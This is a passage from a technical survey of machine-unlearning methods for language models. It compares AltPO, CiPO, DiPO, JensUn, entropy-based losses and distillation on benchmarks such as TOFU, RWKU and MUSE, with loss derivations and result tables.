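TOFU is an easy test of training a model to give false answers, because the authors it covers are fictional and the exact retain set is available. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can forget 200 famous people, and supplies neither a forget corpus nor a retain corpus. Jin, Cao and colleagues had the model write true and fabricated descriptions of each person. One of their baselines was DPO with the fabricated text preferred over the true text, which is close to AltPO without a retain loss.

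With full fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B, averaged over 100 people whom they unlearned one at a time, the results were:

| Method | Forget questions | Related knowledge | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.6 | 90.7 | 53.5 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 41.2 |
| Training on refusals | 33.1 | 67.4 | 59.3 |
| DPO with fabricated descriptions | 41.9 | 55.2 | 25.8 |

DPO made the model forget less than NPO did, and it did more damage to both related knowledge and general facts, which TriviaQA tests. Related knowledge means facts near the target, so if the target is Stephen King, one such fact is who played a character in a film of one of his novels. Jin and colleagues argue that rewarding fabrication encourages the model to hallucinate more widely. On the smaller Phi-3 model, DPO again harmed related knowledge, lowering the score from 58.3 to 40.1, but the TriviaQA score stayed at 15.1.

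Mekala and colleagues reply that AltPO's retain loss is meant to stop the fabrication from spreading. Their model utility on TOFU did not change, which supports this, but TOFU's retain set resembles the data they used to measure utility.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, tested AltPO itself on RWKU. They also used HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucination on unrelated questions, where a higher score means fewer hallucinations. Cells give accuracy on forget questions, accuracy on retain questions and the HaluEval score:

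| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.92 / 0.92 / 0.71 | 0.80 / 0.83 / 0.82 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.47 / 0.79 / 0.66 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 0.77 |
| NPO | 0.35 / 0.73 / 0.66 | 0.45 / 0.65 / 0.80 |
| Training on refusals | 0.52 / 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.57 / 0.76 |
| DPO with false passages | 0.37 / 0.41 / 0.45 | 0.30 / 0.37 / 0.34 |
| AltPO | 0.28 / 0.53 / 0.45 | 0.28 / 0.46 / 0.57 |

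AltPO forgot the most on Llama-3 but lost far more retained knowledge than NPO. The comparison is fairer on Mistral, where gradient ascent, refusal training and AltPO reached about the same accuracy on forget questions. AltPO's retain accuracy there was more than ten points below the other two. Its HaluEval score also fell sharply on both models. Refusal training's high HaluEval score on Llama-3 may be an artefact, since Ye and colleagues suspect that HaluEval gives higher scores to models that refuse too often.

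These results are the best evidence that false answers can teach a model a habit of making things up, but they may not show AltPO at its best. RWKU supplies no retain corpus, and Ye and colleagues' formula for training on false answers has no retain term. If their AltPO runs also lacked one, they were missing the safeguard that Mekala and colleagues rely on. Comparing runs with and without retain data on real people would settle the point.

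### Should the false answers agree with one another?

Ye and colleagues trace part of the damage to contradictions in the training text. If one passage gives Stephen King's birthplace as Beijing and another gives it as Tokyo, the two push the model's weights in different directions. When they compared the gradients of pairs of passages, nearly half of the pairs of false passages had conflicting gradients, compared with fewer than a tenth of the pairs of true ones.

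To remove the conflicts, they had a language model write one consistent false profile for each person, in which, for example, birthplace and country changed together. The model then wrote 500 passages from the profile, and a pattern-matching check rejected any that departed from it. Training on these passages lowered accuracy on forget questions to 0.38, compared with 0.49 for the unconstrained passages, while retain accuracy stayed at 0.57. The gain in forgetting disappeared when 10% or more of the passages were unconstrained. Even with consistent passages, TriviaQA accuracy fell from 0.475 to 0.441 as a side effect.

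This advice conflicts with AltPO, which trains on four different jobs for Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father so that the model won't settle on one. But Ye and colleagues tested consistency using ordinary training on false passages, with no term that lowers the probability of the old answer. When Mekala and colleagues went from one alternate answer to five, FQ rose and MU did not fall, so contradictory answers may do less harm when the loss includes a negative term. A consistent profile also makes the misinformation problem worse, because it trains the model to tell one false story without hesitation.

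Mekala and colleagues propose handling misinformation by filtering out the model's low-confidence replies, but they did not test such a filter. They also leave open whether an unlearned model should guess like a retrained one or admit ignorance, and suggest that developers train the behaviour they want after the forgetting step. The choice hardly matters for an invented author, but when a real person has asked a company to delete accurate data, a model that invents a job or a birthplace for them may be worse than one that declines to answer.

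The alternates can also leak the facts they are meant to replace. Another TOFU question asks how the professions of the author Rajeev Majumdar's parents influenced his work, without naming the professions. Two of the five alternates describe his father as a painter and his mother as an author, and two more refer to the same two arts. These details probably come from the data to be forgotten, in which case training would raise the probability of some true facts.

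Mekala and colleagues suggest generating the alternate answers with a model that never trained on the forget set, and alternates from the base Llama-2 model worked about as well. This removes one source of leaks, but the model can still copy details from the true answer if the prompt contains it. A developer could check the alternates for copied facts before training, with some extra work.

The basic method takes little human effort. For TOFU's 10% split, a model can automatically write the 2,000 short answers needed, five alternates for each of 400 questions. Mekala and colleagues train for two epochs instead of ten to match the baselines' number of training steps. Ye and colleagues' consistent profiles take more work, and their checks suit facts such as birthplaces better than open-ended text. Mekala and colleagues also designed AltPO for question-answer pairs and say other formats would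 need changes.

### Reasoning models

Models that write out their reasoning before answering can reveal a forgotten fact in that reasoning even when the final answer is harmless. *CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026) adapts the pairing of false and true answers to this case. The original model first writes a false answer, then a chain of reasoning that leads to it. After a warm-up period of ordinary training on these examples, each round samples the current model's own reasoning and answer as the dispreferred side, whereas AltPO uses the same old answer throughout. CiPO's loss combines SimPO with an ordinary training loss on the false examples and a retain loss.

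Li, Chen and Ding tested CiPO on 260 questions about private details of real public figures, half to forget and half to retain. With an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy, forget | Leakage in the reasoning | Accuracy, retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| NPO | 0.37 | No reasoning left | 0.23 |
| Training on refusals, reasoning included | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
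| CiPO | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

CiPO kept the retained knowledge and forgot slightly more than NPO. After NPO, the model no longer reasoned at all. The paper describes the removal of knowledge from the reasoning as complete, but leakage fell by a little under half. On the 10% split of a version of TOFU with reasoning traces, CiPO lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 62% to 59%. Accuracy was zero after NPO and every refusal method, so the baselines' training settings may have been too harsh for this model.

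In an ablation on the 1% split, forgetting was substantially worse when the dispreferred samples stayed fixed instead of changing each round. Training on the false examples alone produced almost no forgetting, as Mekala and colleagues found with AltPO. CiPO's comparisons don't include AltPO, so they don't show how much the changing samples would improve on it.

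## Can the target be a probability distribution instead of a written answer?

AltPO needs a model to write five false answers for every forget question, and those answers can contradict one another or repeat the facts they replace. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution Preference Optimization*, argue that a developer can instead state a preference directly about the probabilities of the next token. Nobody can list all the good answers to a question, but a model writes one token at a time from a fixed vocabulary, about 32,000 tokens for Llama-2, so all the possible next tokens can be listed. Raising the probabilities of some tokens and lowering those of others gives a preferred distribution without a written answer.

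### From preferred answers to preferred distributions

Their method, DiPO, extends the reasoning behind DPO. DPO assumes a model that earns as much reward as it can while paying a penalty, scaled by β, for drifting from the reference model. The best such model has a known formula, and solving it backwards gives the reward in terms of probabilities. A token-level version of DPO does this at every position. If p and p_ref are the next-token distributions of the current and original models, the reward for choosing token v is

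reward(v) = β log( p(v)/p_ref(v) ) + β KL(p_ref, p)

The last term is the same for every token and makes the average reward under the original model zero.

Qin and colleagues then average this reward over a whole distribution Q and add up the positions in the answer:

reward(Q) = β × sum over positions of ( KL(Q, p_ref) − KL(Q, p) + KL(p_ref, p) )

Q earns a high reward when the current model is closer to it than the original model was. Like DPO, DiPO passes the difference between two rewards through the function σ. With a preferred distribution W and a dispreferred distribution L at each position,

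DiPO loss = −log σ( reward(W) − reward(L) )

The KL(p_ref, p) terms cancel, and the four that remain combine into a simpler expression:

reward(W) − reward(L) = β × sum over positions and tokens of ( W(v) − L(v) ) × log( p(v)/p_ref(v) )

DPO compares the log-ratio of one written answer with that of another, while DiPO compares two weighted averages of log-ratios over the vocabulary. If W and L are held fixed during a training step, the loss pushes the logit of token v by

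β × ( 1 − σ(reward(W) − reward(L)) ) × ( W(v) − L(v) )

The middle factor acts as NPO's forgetting weight, starting at one half and shrinking as the model moves toward W and away from L. The push has no factor 1 − p, so DiPO moves a fully memorised token from the first step, whereas NPO barely moves it at first.

### A worked example with four tokens

DiPO builds W and L from the model's own logits. It selects the top 5% of the vocabulary by likelihood, plus any other token at least a twentieth as likely as the most likely one. To get L, it adds α times each selected token's logit to that logit. To get W, it subtracts the same amount. It leaves the other logits unchanged.

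Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens and the model is completing a sentence about where Hina Ameen was born. Karachi is the only token that passes the filter. With α = 0.5, its logit of 6 becomes 9 in L and 3 in W:

| Token | Logit | Current probability | L | W | W − L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karachi | 6 | 0.973 | 0.999 | 0.644 | −0.355 |
| Lahore | 2 | 0.018 | 0.001 | 0.237 | +0.236 |
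| Islamabad | 1 | 0.007 | below 0.001 | 0.087 | +0.087 |
| Multan | 0 | 0.002 | below 0.001 | 0.032 | +0.032 |

The first step lowers Karachi's logit and raises the other three, Lahore's the most because the model already ranked it second. Gradient ascent would also lower Karachi's logit, but with a gradient of magnitude only 1 − 0.973 = 0.027.

Suppose training then changes the four probabilities to 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. With W and L unchanged, the sum in the reward formula is 1.27 for this position, and at β = 1 the middle factor falls from 0.5 to 0.22. Qin and colleagues use β = 0.05. At that value a single position hardly changes the factor, but fifty similar positions would lower it to 0.04. Their algorithm recomputes W and L from the current model at every step, so the target changes too. Karachi still has the highest probability in the table's W, but later steps can lower that probability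 further.

The construction has two weaknesses. The loss uses the old answer only as context for each position, and it lowers the probability of whatever token the model is confident about there, including "of" after "University". Qin and colleagues reply that because the vocabulary is so large, suppressing a few harmless tokens is unlikely to make the model produce sensitive ones. This argument addresses leaks but not damage to the model's grammar.

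The other weakness is that W and L depend on the raw size of the logits. Adding 10 to all four logits in the example leaves every probability unchanged. But Karachi's logit is now 16, and halving it gives 8, far below Lahore's 12. Karachi's probability in W is then 0.012 instead of 0.644. The same α can therefore have a much stronger effect on one model than on another.

For retain data, DiPO swaps W and L, which trains the model to be more confident in whatever it already favours.

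### How well DiPO works

Qin and colleagues tested DiPO on TOFU with Llama-2-7B, averaging over five random seeds. Cells give FQ and MU:

| Method | 1% split | 5% split | 10% split | 10% split, final epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.71 / 0.56 | 0.54 / 0.15 | 0.10 / 0.07 | below 0.001 / 0.00 |
| NPO + retain loss | 0.71 / 0.58 | 0.74 / 0.53 | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.17 / 0.53 |
| DiPO | 0.99 / 0.59 | 0.95 / 0.56 | 0.86 / 0.57 | 0.84 / 0.56 |

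The first three columns use the epoch with the best FQ, so DiPO's most useful result is in the last column. DiPO's score barely changed by the end of training, while NPO's fell by more than half.

DiPO also beat AltPO on the 10% split, with an FQ of 0.86 against 0.58 and almost the same MU. The size of the lead is uncertain. Qin and colleagues say they show the best seed for both methods, but DiPO's figures are identical to its five-seed averages. Mekala and colleagues also measured a higher FQ of 0.74 for AltPO on this split.

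Qin and colleagues give sample replies but did not measure how sensible the replies are overall, and sensible replies were AltPO's main strength. They also count one leak as a success. When asked which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa usually writes in (the true answer is English), the DiPO model said that her earlier works were in English and her newest ones in Chinese.

The ablations show that DiPO depends heavily on its own retain loss. When Qin and colleagues replaced that loss with the ordinary one, FQ on the 10% split fell to 0.00003 and MU rose to 0.65. Replacing DiPO's forget loss with NPO's gave an FQ of 0.03 and an MU of almost zero. They kept the retain weight at 1 in every combination, so the mixed versions may have failed because their forget and retain losses differed greatly in size. With no retain loss and different settings, DiPO reached an FQ of about 0.51 but an MU of only 0.18.

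The results on the MUSE news articles are much weaker. DiPO preserved knowledge of the retain set well, with a KnowMem of 51.5 against 53.8 for the retrained model and 40.5 for NPO with a retain loss. But KnowMem on the forget set fell only from 62.9 to 53.2, far above the retrained model's 33.1, and VerbMem was 31.7, against the retrained model's 20.8. PrivLeak was 98.1. Qin and colleagues suggest that their simple way of building W and L may not be enough to protect against attacks that detect training data.

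### JensUn and the Jensen-Shannon divergence

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, use a much narrower target. Their method, JensUn, takes the refusal "No idea", repeats it until it is as long as the old answer, and at each position pulls the model toward a distribution that gives the required token a probability of 1. Ordinary refusal training has the same target. JensUn differs in measuring the distance with the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each distribution with their average M:

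JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

Let p be the probability that the model gives the target token. M gives that token (1 + p)/2 and every other token half of the model's probability. The two parts are

½ KL(target, M) = ½ log( 2/(1 + p) )

½ KL(model, M) = ½ p log( 2p/(1 + p) ) + ½ (1 − p) log 2

and they add up to

JS loss = log 2 + ½ p log p − ½ (1 + p) log(1 + p)

The last two terms lower the loss or leave it unchanged, so it never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. It approaches that value as p goes to zero, and it is zero when p is 1. The derivative with respect to p is ½ log(p/(1 + p)). Multiplying by p gives the slope with respect to log p:

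slope = ½ p log( p/(1 + p) )

The slope is always negative, so training raises p, but it is close to zero when p is small. The KL divergence from this target to the model is −log p, the ordinary training loss. It has no upper limit, and its slope in log p is −1 at every p. Multiplying either slope by 1 − p gives the size of the pull on the target token's logit:

| p | JS loss | KL loss | Size of JS slope | JS pull on logit | KL pull on logit |
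|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.69 | 6.91 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.67 | 4.61 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 2.30 | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.275 | 0.137 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.336 | 0.034 | 0.100 |

The JS pull is strongest when p is about a third. Like JS, FLAT starts slowly when its template is unlikely. Singh and colleagues argue that a slow start, which seemed a drawback in FLAT, is the main advantage of JS. Their retain loss is the JS divergence between the current and original models on retain data. The two models are identical at first, so this loss starts with no gradient. A KL forget loss has its largest gradient at that point, when the retain loss cannot oppose it, and the early updates do damage that later training does not repair.

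Their plots are consistent with this explanation. With JS, the forget and retain gradients stayed similar in size and the quality of the model's replies stayed stable. With KL, the forget gradient was much larger early on, and reply quality dropped and never recovered.

The small gradients alone can't explain the difference, because AdamW rescales its updates. The relative strength of the retain and forget losses matters more. For small changes to the model, a JS retain loss is about a quarter as strong as a KL one, but at p = 0.001 the JS forget loss is nearly 300 times weaker than the KL one. Early in training, using JS instead of KL for both losses therefore makes the retain loss count about 70 times more relative to the forget loss.

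### How Singh and colleagues tested JensUn

Singh and colleagues wrote a benchmark, Less Prominent Facts. Its 100 forget questions cover five historical events, such as the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, and its 500 retain questions cover related events. The model learned these facts in pretraining, so the benchmark doesn't need invented authors. The answers are names, dates and places that are hard to guess.

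They also replaced ROUGE with a language model that judges whether each reply contains the correct answer. When the reference sentence is "The capital of France is Paris", ROUGE gives "The capital of France is Marseille" a higher score than "Paris is the capital of France". They asked each forget question in 15 paraphrases, with and without three retain questions and answers before it, and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every version. This stricter test raised measured accuracy on forget questions by 31 points for the original 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model and by up to 43 points for unlearned models.

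The win rate in the table below comes from a judge that compares the unlearned model's replies to general requests with the original model's, so 0.5 means equal quality:

| Method | Accuracy, forget | Accuracy, retain | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.0% | 60.1% | 59.6% | 0.50 |
| Gradient difference | 2.0% | 46.8% | 57.5% | 0.22 |
| NPO | 6.0% | 44.8% | 57.6% | 0.27 |
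| SimNPO | 32.0% | 50.4% | 57.7% | 0.10 |
| RMU | 12.0% | 59.1% | 49.6% | 0.37 |
| KL toward the refusal | 1.0% | 51.3% | 58.1% | 0.36 |
| JensUn | 0.0% | 56.0% | 57.7% | 0.48 |

The KL row is the closest test of the divergence, since it uses the same refusal as JS. JS kept about five points more retained knowledge and gave much better replies. The KL model scored slightly higher on MMLU, so that benchmark alone would not have shown the difference in reply quality. Singh and colleagues report only two learning rates for the KL version, one of which left 66% of the forget answers, so a rate between the two might do better.

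JensUn is also sensitive to its settings. Raising the retain weight from 2 to 3 increased accuracy on the forget questions from 2% to 38%.

The refusal rarely spread to related questions. Of 4,000 replies to retain questions, 4.2% were refusals or repeated fragments of a refusal. The share was 9.0% for questions close to the Cod Wars, one of the forgotten events. Replacing "No idea" with "Don't know that" also removed every forget answer, with a win rate of 0.44.

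On the harder RWKU benchmark, Singh and colleagues trained a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 model to forget ten famous people at once. JensUn lowered accuracy on the forget questions from 78.6% to 6.1%, while NPO lowered it to 50.4%. But JensUn also lowered accuracy on questions about related knowledge from 60.8% to 42.4%. When they used the same settings for twenty people, accuracy on the forget questions was 16.9%.

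### Does the forgetting last?

To see whether the facts would come back, Singh and colleagues trained the unlearned models for 600 more steps, either on unrelated general knowledge or on the benchmark's own retain questions. The table gives accuracy on the forget questions:

| Method and number of unlearning steps | After unlearning | After training on unrelated facts | After training on retain questions |
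|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, 400 | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| RMU, 400 | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| KL toward the refusal, 200 | 1% | 40% | 51% |
| KL toward the refusal, 400 | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| JensUn, 200 | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The model from the main comparison, which had 200 unlearning steps, recovered 23% of the answers after training on the retain questions. Doubling the steps reduced this to 3%, and the win rate was 0.53, so the longer run did no visible harm. Extra steps did not make the KL version more resistant.

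Singh and colleagues then gave an attacker the forget questions for two of the five events. After 1,000 steps of training on them, the model answered 9 of the 60 questions about the other three events. Storing the weights at 8-bit or 4-bit precision recovered nothing.

This is unusually strong evidence of durable forgetting, but it comes only from the answers the model writes. JensUn trains the model on the question followed by the refusal, so it never directly lowers the probability of the old answer's later tokens given the earlier ones. Mekala and colleagues found that training toward a new answer without a term against the old one left FQ near zero. When Singh and colleagues added the first few letters of the answer to the question, the model trained with JensUn still revealed nothing. An attacker who can read the model's probabilities might find more.

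### Losses that flatten the output

JensUn's target puts all the probability on one token, whereas a maximum-entropy loss pulls the model toward the uniform distribution, which gives each of the V tokens in the vocabulary a probability of 1/V. The loss is −(1/V) times the sum of log p(v) over the vocabulary, and its gradient with respect to each token's logit is p(v) − 1/V. For a memorised token, this gradient is close to its maximum from the start, which pushes the logit down strongly, and it shrinks as the distribution flattens. Like DiPO, this loss needs no written answer, but a model that reached its target would output random tokens.

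Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, compared maximum entropy with NPO on TOFU, using a retain loss with both. They measured utility and forgetting with their own scores, each from 0 to 100. On the 1% split, maximum entropy did better than NPO on both utility (72.5 against 64.1) and forgetting (75.0 against 71.1). On the 10% split, its utility was still much higher (73.4 against 56.6), but its forgetting score fell to 46.0, against 73.0 for NPO.

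Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, blame the fading gradient for slow progress late in training. They propose logit-margin flattening, which skips the conversion to probabilities:

flattening loss = average over tokens of ( largest logit − average logit )²

The loss is zero only when all logits are equal. Because the margin is squared, the gradient shrinks to zero with it, although Entesari and colleagues say that the gradient does not vanish near the uniform distribution. It is still much larger there than the gradient of the entropy loss. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and a margin of 1, the gradient on the largest logit has a magnitude of about 2, compared with less than 0.0001 for the entropy loss.

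They also prove that a small margin limits the probability of the most likely token. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a margin of 5 caps that probability at about 0.005, but a margin of 10 allows up to 0.41.

Their method also has the developer set a limit on the retain loss, slightly above its value for the original model. The weight λ on the retain loss rises whenever that loss is over the limit and falls toward zero when it is under, so retained data affects training mainly when the model's performance on it has dropped too far.

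On TOFU's 10% split, this method had the highest forgetting score on all four models and the highest MU on three of them. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, it scored 0.96 on forgetting and 0.73 on MU, compared with 0.74 and 0.65 for NPO. Its forgetting score was also well above the 0.69 of the retrained model, which is the benchmark's standard.

The replies were also less fluent, scoring 7.7 out of 10 from a judge, against 9.8 for the retrained model. Entesari and colleagues explain that the model no longer writes coherently about the forgotten authors. On the MUSE news articles with Llama-2-7B, the method caused the most forgetting of the five methods tested but preserved the least of the knowledge the model was meant to keep. They did not test relearning, and they fixed λ at 1 for every baseline, which may have put the baselines at a disadvantage.

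### Smoothing over examples instead of tokens

Label smoothing usually means moving a little of the target's probability from the correct label to the others. The label-smoothing paper by Pang and colleagues, which also reran FLAT, applies the idea to training examples instead of tokens. Each forget example comes with K − 1 normal ones, which are similar retain examples or safe texts written by GPT-4o mini. The method, smoothed gradient ascent (SGA), assigns these weights, where a negative weight means unlearning and a positive one means learning:

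forget example: −( 1 − r(K − 1)/K )

each normal example: −r/K

When r = 0, SGA is the same as gradient ascent (GA). With K = 4 and r = −0.8, the forget example gets a weight of −1.6 and each normal example gets +0.2. A positive r such as 0.4 gives weights of −0.7 and −0.1, which makes the model unlearn the normal examples too. SGA is therefore closer to GA with a small, well-chosen retain set than to a method whose target is a distribution.

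Negative values of r worked best on two of the three models that Pang and colleagues tested on TOFU's 1% split. FQ rose from 0.054 with GA to 0.40 on OPT-2.7B, and from 0.054 to 0.097 on Phi-1.5. On Llama-2-7B, the best FQ only matched GA's 0.007, though normal examples from GPT-4o mini raised it to 0.27. These differences are weak evidence because the split is so small.

SGA did not stop GA from collapsing on larger forget sets. On the MUSE news articles, SGA scored 1.9 on KnowMem for the retain set, against 55.0 for the retrained model. On the Harry Potter books, the OPT-2.7B setting that came closest to the retrained model on forgetting also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 16 to about 10^72.

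### Copying a teacher's distribution

Eldan and Russinovich's method for making a model forget the Harry Potter books adjusts the logits at each position but then trains on only the most likely token. Wang, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Forget Quality and Model Utility*, lower the logits by the same formula, also using a further-trained copy of the model, but train the model to imitate the whole resulting distribution, called the teacher, in a process known as distillation. They say that the teacher does poorly when used on its own, especially on reworded questions, and that it needs two models to run.

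Distillation usually minimises the forward KL divergence, the sum of q log(q/p), where q is the teacher's probability and p the model's. Wang, Zi and colleagues minimise the reverse, the sum of p log(p/q). Suppose the teacher gives Karachi 0.001, Lahore 0.499, and Islamabad and Multan 0.25 each. One model still gives Karachi 0.10 and splits the rest as the teacher does. Another gives Karachi 0.001 but puts 0.979 on Lahore and 0.01 on each of the other two:

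| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Still leaks Karachi | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Settles on Lahore | 1.27 | 0.60 |

Forward KL hardly penalises the leak but heavily penalises ignoring any token to which the teacher gives high probability. Reverse KL penalises the leak almost four times as much, and penalises a model less for picking one wrong city. Wang, Zi and colleagues add that lowering some logits raises the probabilities of other tokens, so the teacher's most likely tokens may be meaningless and are not worth learning.

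On TOFU's 10% split, their method passed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality without using retain data, measured at the epoch where forget quality peaked. Average accuracy on general reasoning tests fell from 58.3% to 57.3% with their method, to 55.7% with NPO and to 53.6% with GA. They also report that reverse KL worked better than forward KL.

Zare Zade and colleagues get good results with forward KL using a different teacher, the original model with a higher temperature in its attention layers. These layers control how much each earlier token influences the next prediction, and a higher temperature spreads that influence more evenly. In their tests on TOFU answers, this made words that carry facts much less likely, while the probability of words such as "is" and "the" fell less. The teacher can therefore still write sentences but has trouble recalling facts.

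The model trained this way scored 73.8 for utility and 78.7 for forgetting on the 10% split with an ordinary retain loss, ahead of both NPO and maximum entropy. Reverse KL may matter most when the teacher's likely tokens are by-products of lowering other logits. A teacher that writes coherent text is safer to imitate in full.

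## Which design choices matter when methods are compared on equal terms?

Most of the losses described so far act on the model in the same way, though few of their formulas look alike. They lower the probability of the old answer's tokens, and some also raise the probability of a new answer's tokens. They differ mainly in how strongly they change these probabilities at each stage of training.

### One formula for most of the losses

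For one forget example, the gradient of most of these losses has the form

gradient = sum over old-answer tokens of w × (gradient of log p) − sum over new-answer tokens of v × (gradient of log p)

Here w is the forgetting weight and v is the weight on a token of the replacement answer, if there is one. Gradient ascent (GA) sets w to 1 and v to 0. NPO, SimNPO, WGA, TNPO and SatImp also have v = 0, but their w shrinks as the old answer becomes less likely. Training on refusals has w = 0 and v = 1. AltPO uses the same shrinking weight for both terms, and FLAT makes both weights proportional to the token's current probability. A retain loss adds λ times its own gradient.

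The table shows how strongly each method pushes on the logit of one token in an old answer. The original model gives the token a probability of 0.9, and unlearning later lowers it to 0.1. The push is w × (1 − p), and the last column is the later push divided by the earlier one. NPO, SimNPO and FLAT compute their weights from the whole answer, so their rows assume that the probabilities of all its tokens fall together. The NPO row assumes a 20-token answer, and the SimNPO and FLAT weights are shown before dividing by answer length.

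| Loss | w at p = 0.9 | w at p = 0.1 | Later push ÷ earlier push |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| FLAT with KL | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| SimNPO, β = 2.5 | 0.87 | 0.006 | 0.07 |
| TNPO, β = 4 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.003 |
| WGA, α = 5 | 0.59 | 0.00001 | 0.0002 |

Under GA, the push grows ninefold as the model forgets the token, while under WGA it falls to about 1/6,500 of its starting strength. FLAT's push falls by only about half, less than NPO's, which may be one reason FLAT collapsed suddenly on WMDP between its first and second epochs.

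The formula leaves out several things that affect the result, including the learning rate and the length of training. Because AdamW rescales its updates, halving every w is roughly the same as doubling λ. Two tokens with the same w can also damage other knowledge by very different amounts, which the G-effect measures. Finally, the formula doesn't determine which tokens become more likely when another token's probability falls.

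DiPO, logit-margin flattening and TIF's logit preference loss act directly on the logits, and RMU acts on the model's internal activations, so they don't fit the formula and have no forgetting weight of this kind.

### One method, three scores

Training settings can change a method's score enormously. Three groups measured NPO on TOFU's 10% split with Llama-2-7B and a retain loss:

| | Mekala and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Wang, Zhou and colleagues |
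|---|---|---|---|
| FQ | 0.68 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| MU | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| β | 0.01 to 0.1, searched | 0.05 to 0.2, searched | 0.5, after tuning |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.00005, searched | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Epochs | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Retain loss | Ordinary, weight 1 to 5 | Ordinary, weight 0.2 to 0.5 | KL penalty |

Wang, Zhou and colleagues report the last FQ as −12.19 and say only that the scale is logarithmic. It must be the natural logarithm, because they report −0.5471 several times on the 1% split, and e^−0.5471 is 0.579, one of the few p-values that a comparison of 40 questions with 40 others can produce. A base-10 logarithm would give 0.284, which is not a possible value.

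NPO easily passes the usual 0.05 threshold in one paper and fails it in the other two. Other groups' results with a retain loss, described earlier, range from 0.17 to 0.47. The spread looks smaller in terms of what the test measures, which is the largest gap between the two distributions of Truth Ratios. With 400 questions on each side, the three p-values correspond to gaps of about 0.05, 0.11 and 0.18, compared with about 0.33 for the untouched model. All three groups' NPO models moved toward the retrained model, but by different amounts.

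β affects when NPO stops. For a 20-token answer, the forgetting weight falls to 0.1 when the average token is at 75% of its original probability if β = 0.5, at 23% if β = 0.1, and at 5% if β = 0.05. NPO in Wang, Zhou and colleagues' runs therefore stopped unlearning the text while the model could still recite much of it. This may explain their low FQ but not their low MU, since stopping early should protect utility. Their retain loss is a likelier cause of the low MU, because Yang and colleagues trained for the same number of epochs at the same learning rate with an ordinary retain loss and lost much less utility.

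Compared with Yang and colleagues, Mekala and colleagues trained for twice as many epochs, allowed larger steps and weighted the retain loss at least twice as heavily. Zhang and colleagues had found that increasing the retain loss's weight raises FQ until the weight reaches about 2. Mekala and colleagues also chose each method's settings with a score that combines the improvement in FQ with the loss of MU, which favored settings with a high FQ. No group changed these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

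Random variation adds to the uncertainty. Mekala and colleagues repeated every run with three seeds. On the 10% split, the standard deviation of FQ was 0.04 for NPO, 0.10 for AltPO and 0.26 for DPO with refusals. AltPO scored 0.74 and NPO scored 0.68, a difference smaller than AltPO's standard deviation.

### Why forget quality and extraction strength disagree

FQ improves as a model becomes more like the retrained model, while extraction strength (ES) on the forget set improves as the model reproduces less of the old text. Forgetting more improves both scores while the model still remembers too much. Once it reproduces less of the text than the retrained model does, further forgetting improves ES but worsens FQ.

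The clearest case is TNPO on TOFU's 5% split with Llama-2-7B. In Wang, Zhou and colleagues' runs, it lowered ES on the forget set from 0.774 to 0.016, so almost nothing was left to extract, but FQ stayed at 1.1 × 10^−14. FQ comes from a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between a model's Truth Ratio distribution and the retrained model's but ignores its direction. That gap was 0.40 both before and after unlearning. The untouched model's Truth Ratios differ because it favours the true answers too much, and TNPO's probably differ by the same amount because it favours them too little.

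When asked which genre an invented author writes in, a model retrained without data about that author may still give "historical fiction" a probability of 0.1, because many authors write it. If unlearning lowers that probability to 0.00001, ES is as good as it can be, but FQ gets worse. The lower probability is clearly better when the target is a pathogen recipe, but when it is one person's deleted record, the lower probability may reveal to an attacker that the record was removed.

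Wang, Zhou and colleagues say this disagreement deserves more attention, and Yang and colleagues call FQ the less meaningful metric. Neither point shows that FQ is wrong, since it measures the classical goal of unlearning, which these groups have chosen not to pursue.

ES scores also vary between papers, though less for some methods than for others. *Learning What to Forget* summarises the trade-off as ES on retained data minus ES on forget data. On the 10% split with Llama-2-7B, WGA scored 0.64 by this measure in both Wang, Zhou and colleagues' runs and Yang and colleagues' runs. NPO scored −0.01 in Wang, Zhou and colleagues' runs and 0.55 in Yang and colleagues' runs. A score near zero can mean that the model has forgotten either nothing or everything, since the untouched model and the model ruined by GA both score about zero.

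*EvoMU* uses the name "extraction strength" for a different quantity, the length-adjusted likelihood of the true answer under the most effective of several extraction prompts. A model can score high on this measure if it gives the answer a fair probability but never outputs it, so these scores aren't comparable with the ES figures given here.

### Equal retention through model mixing

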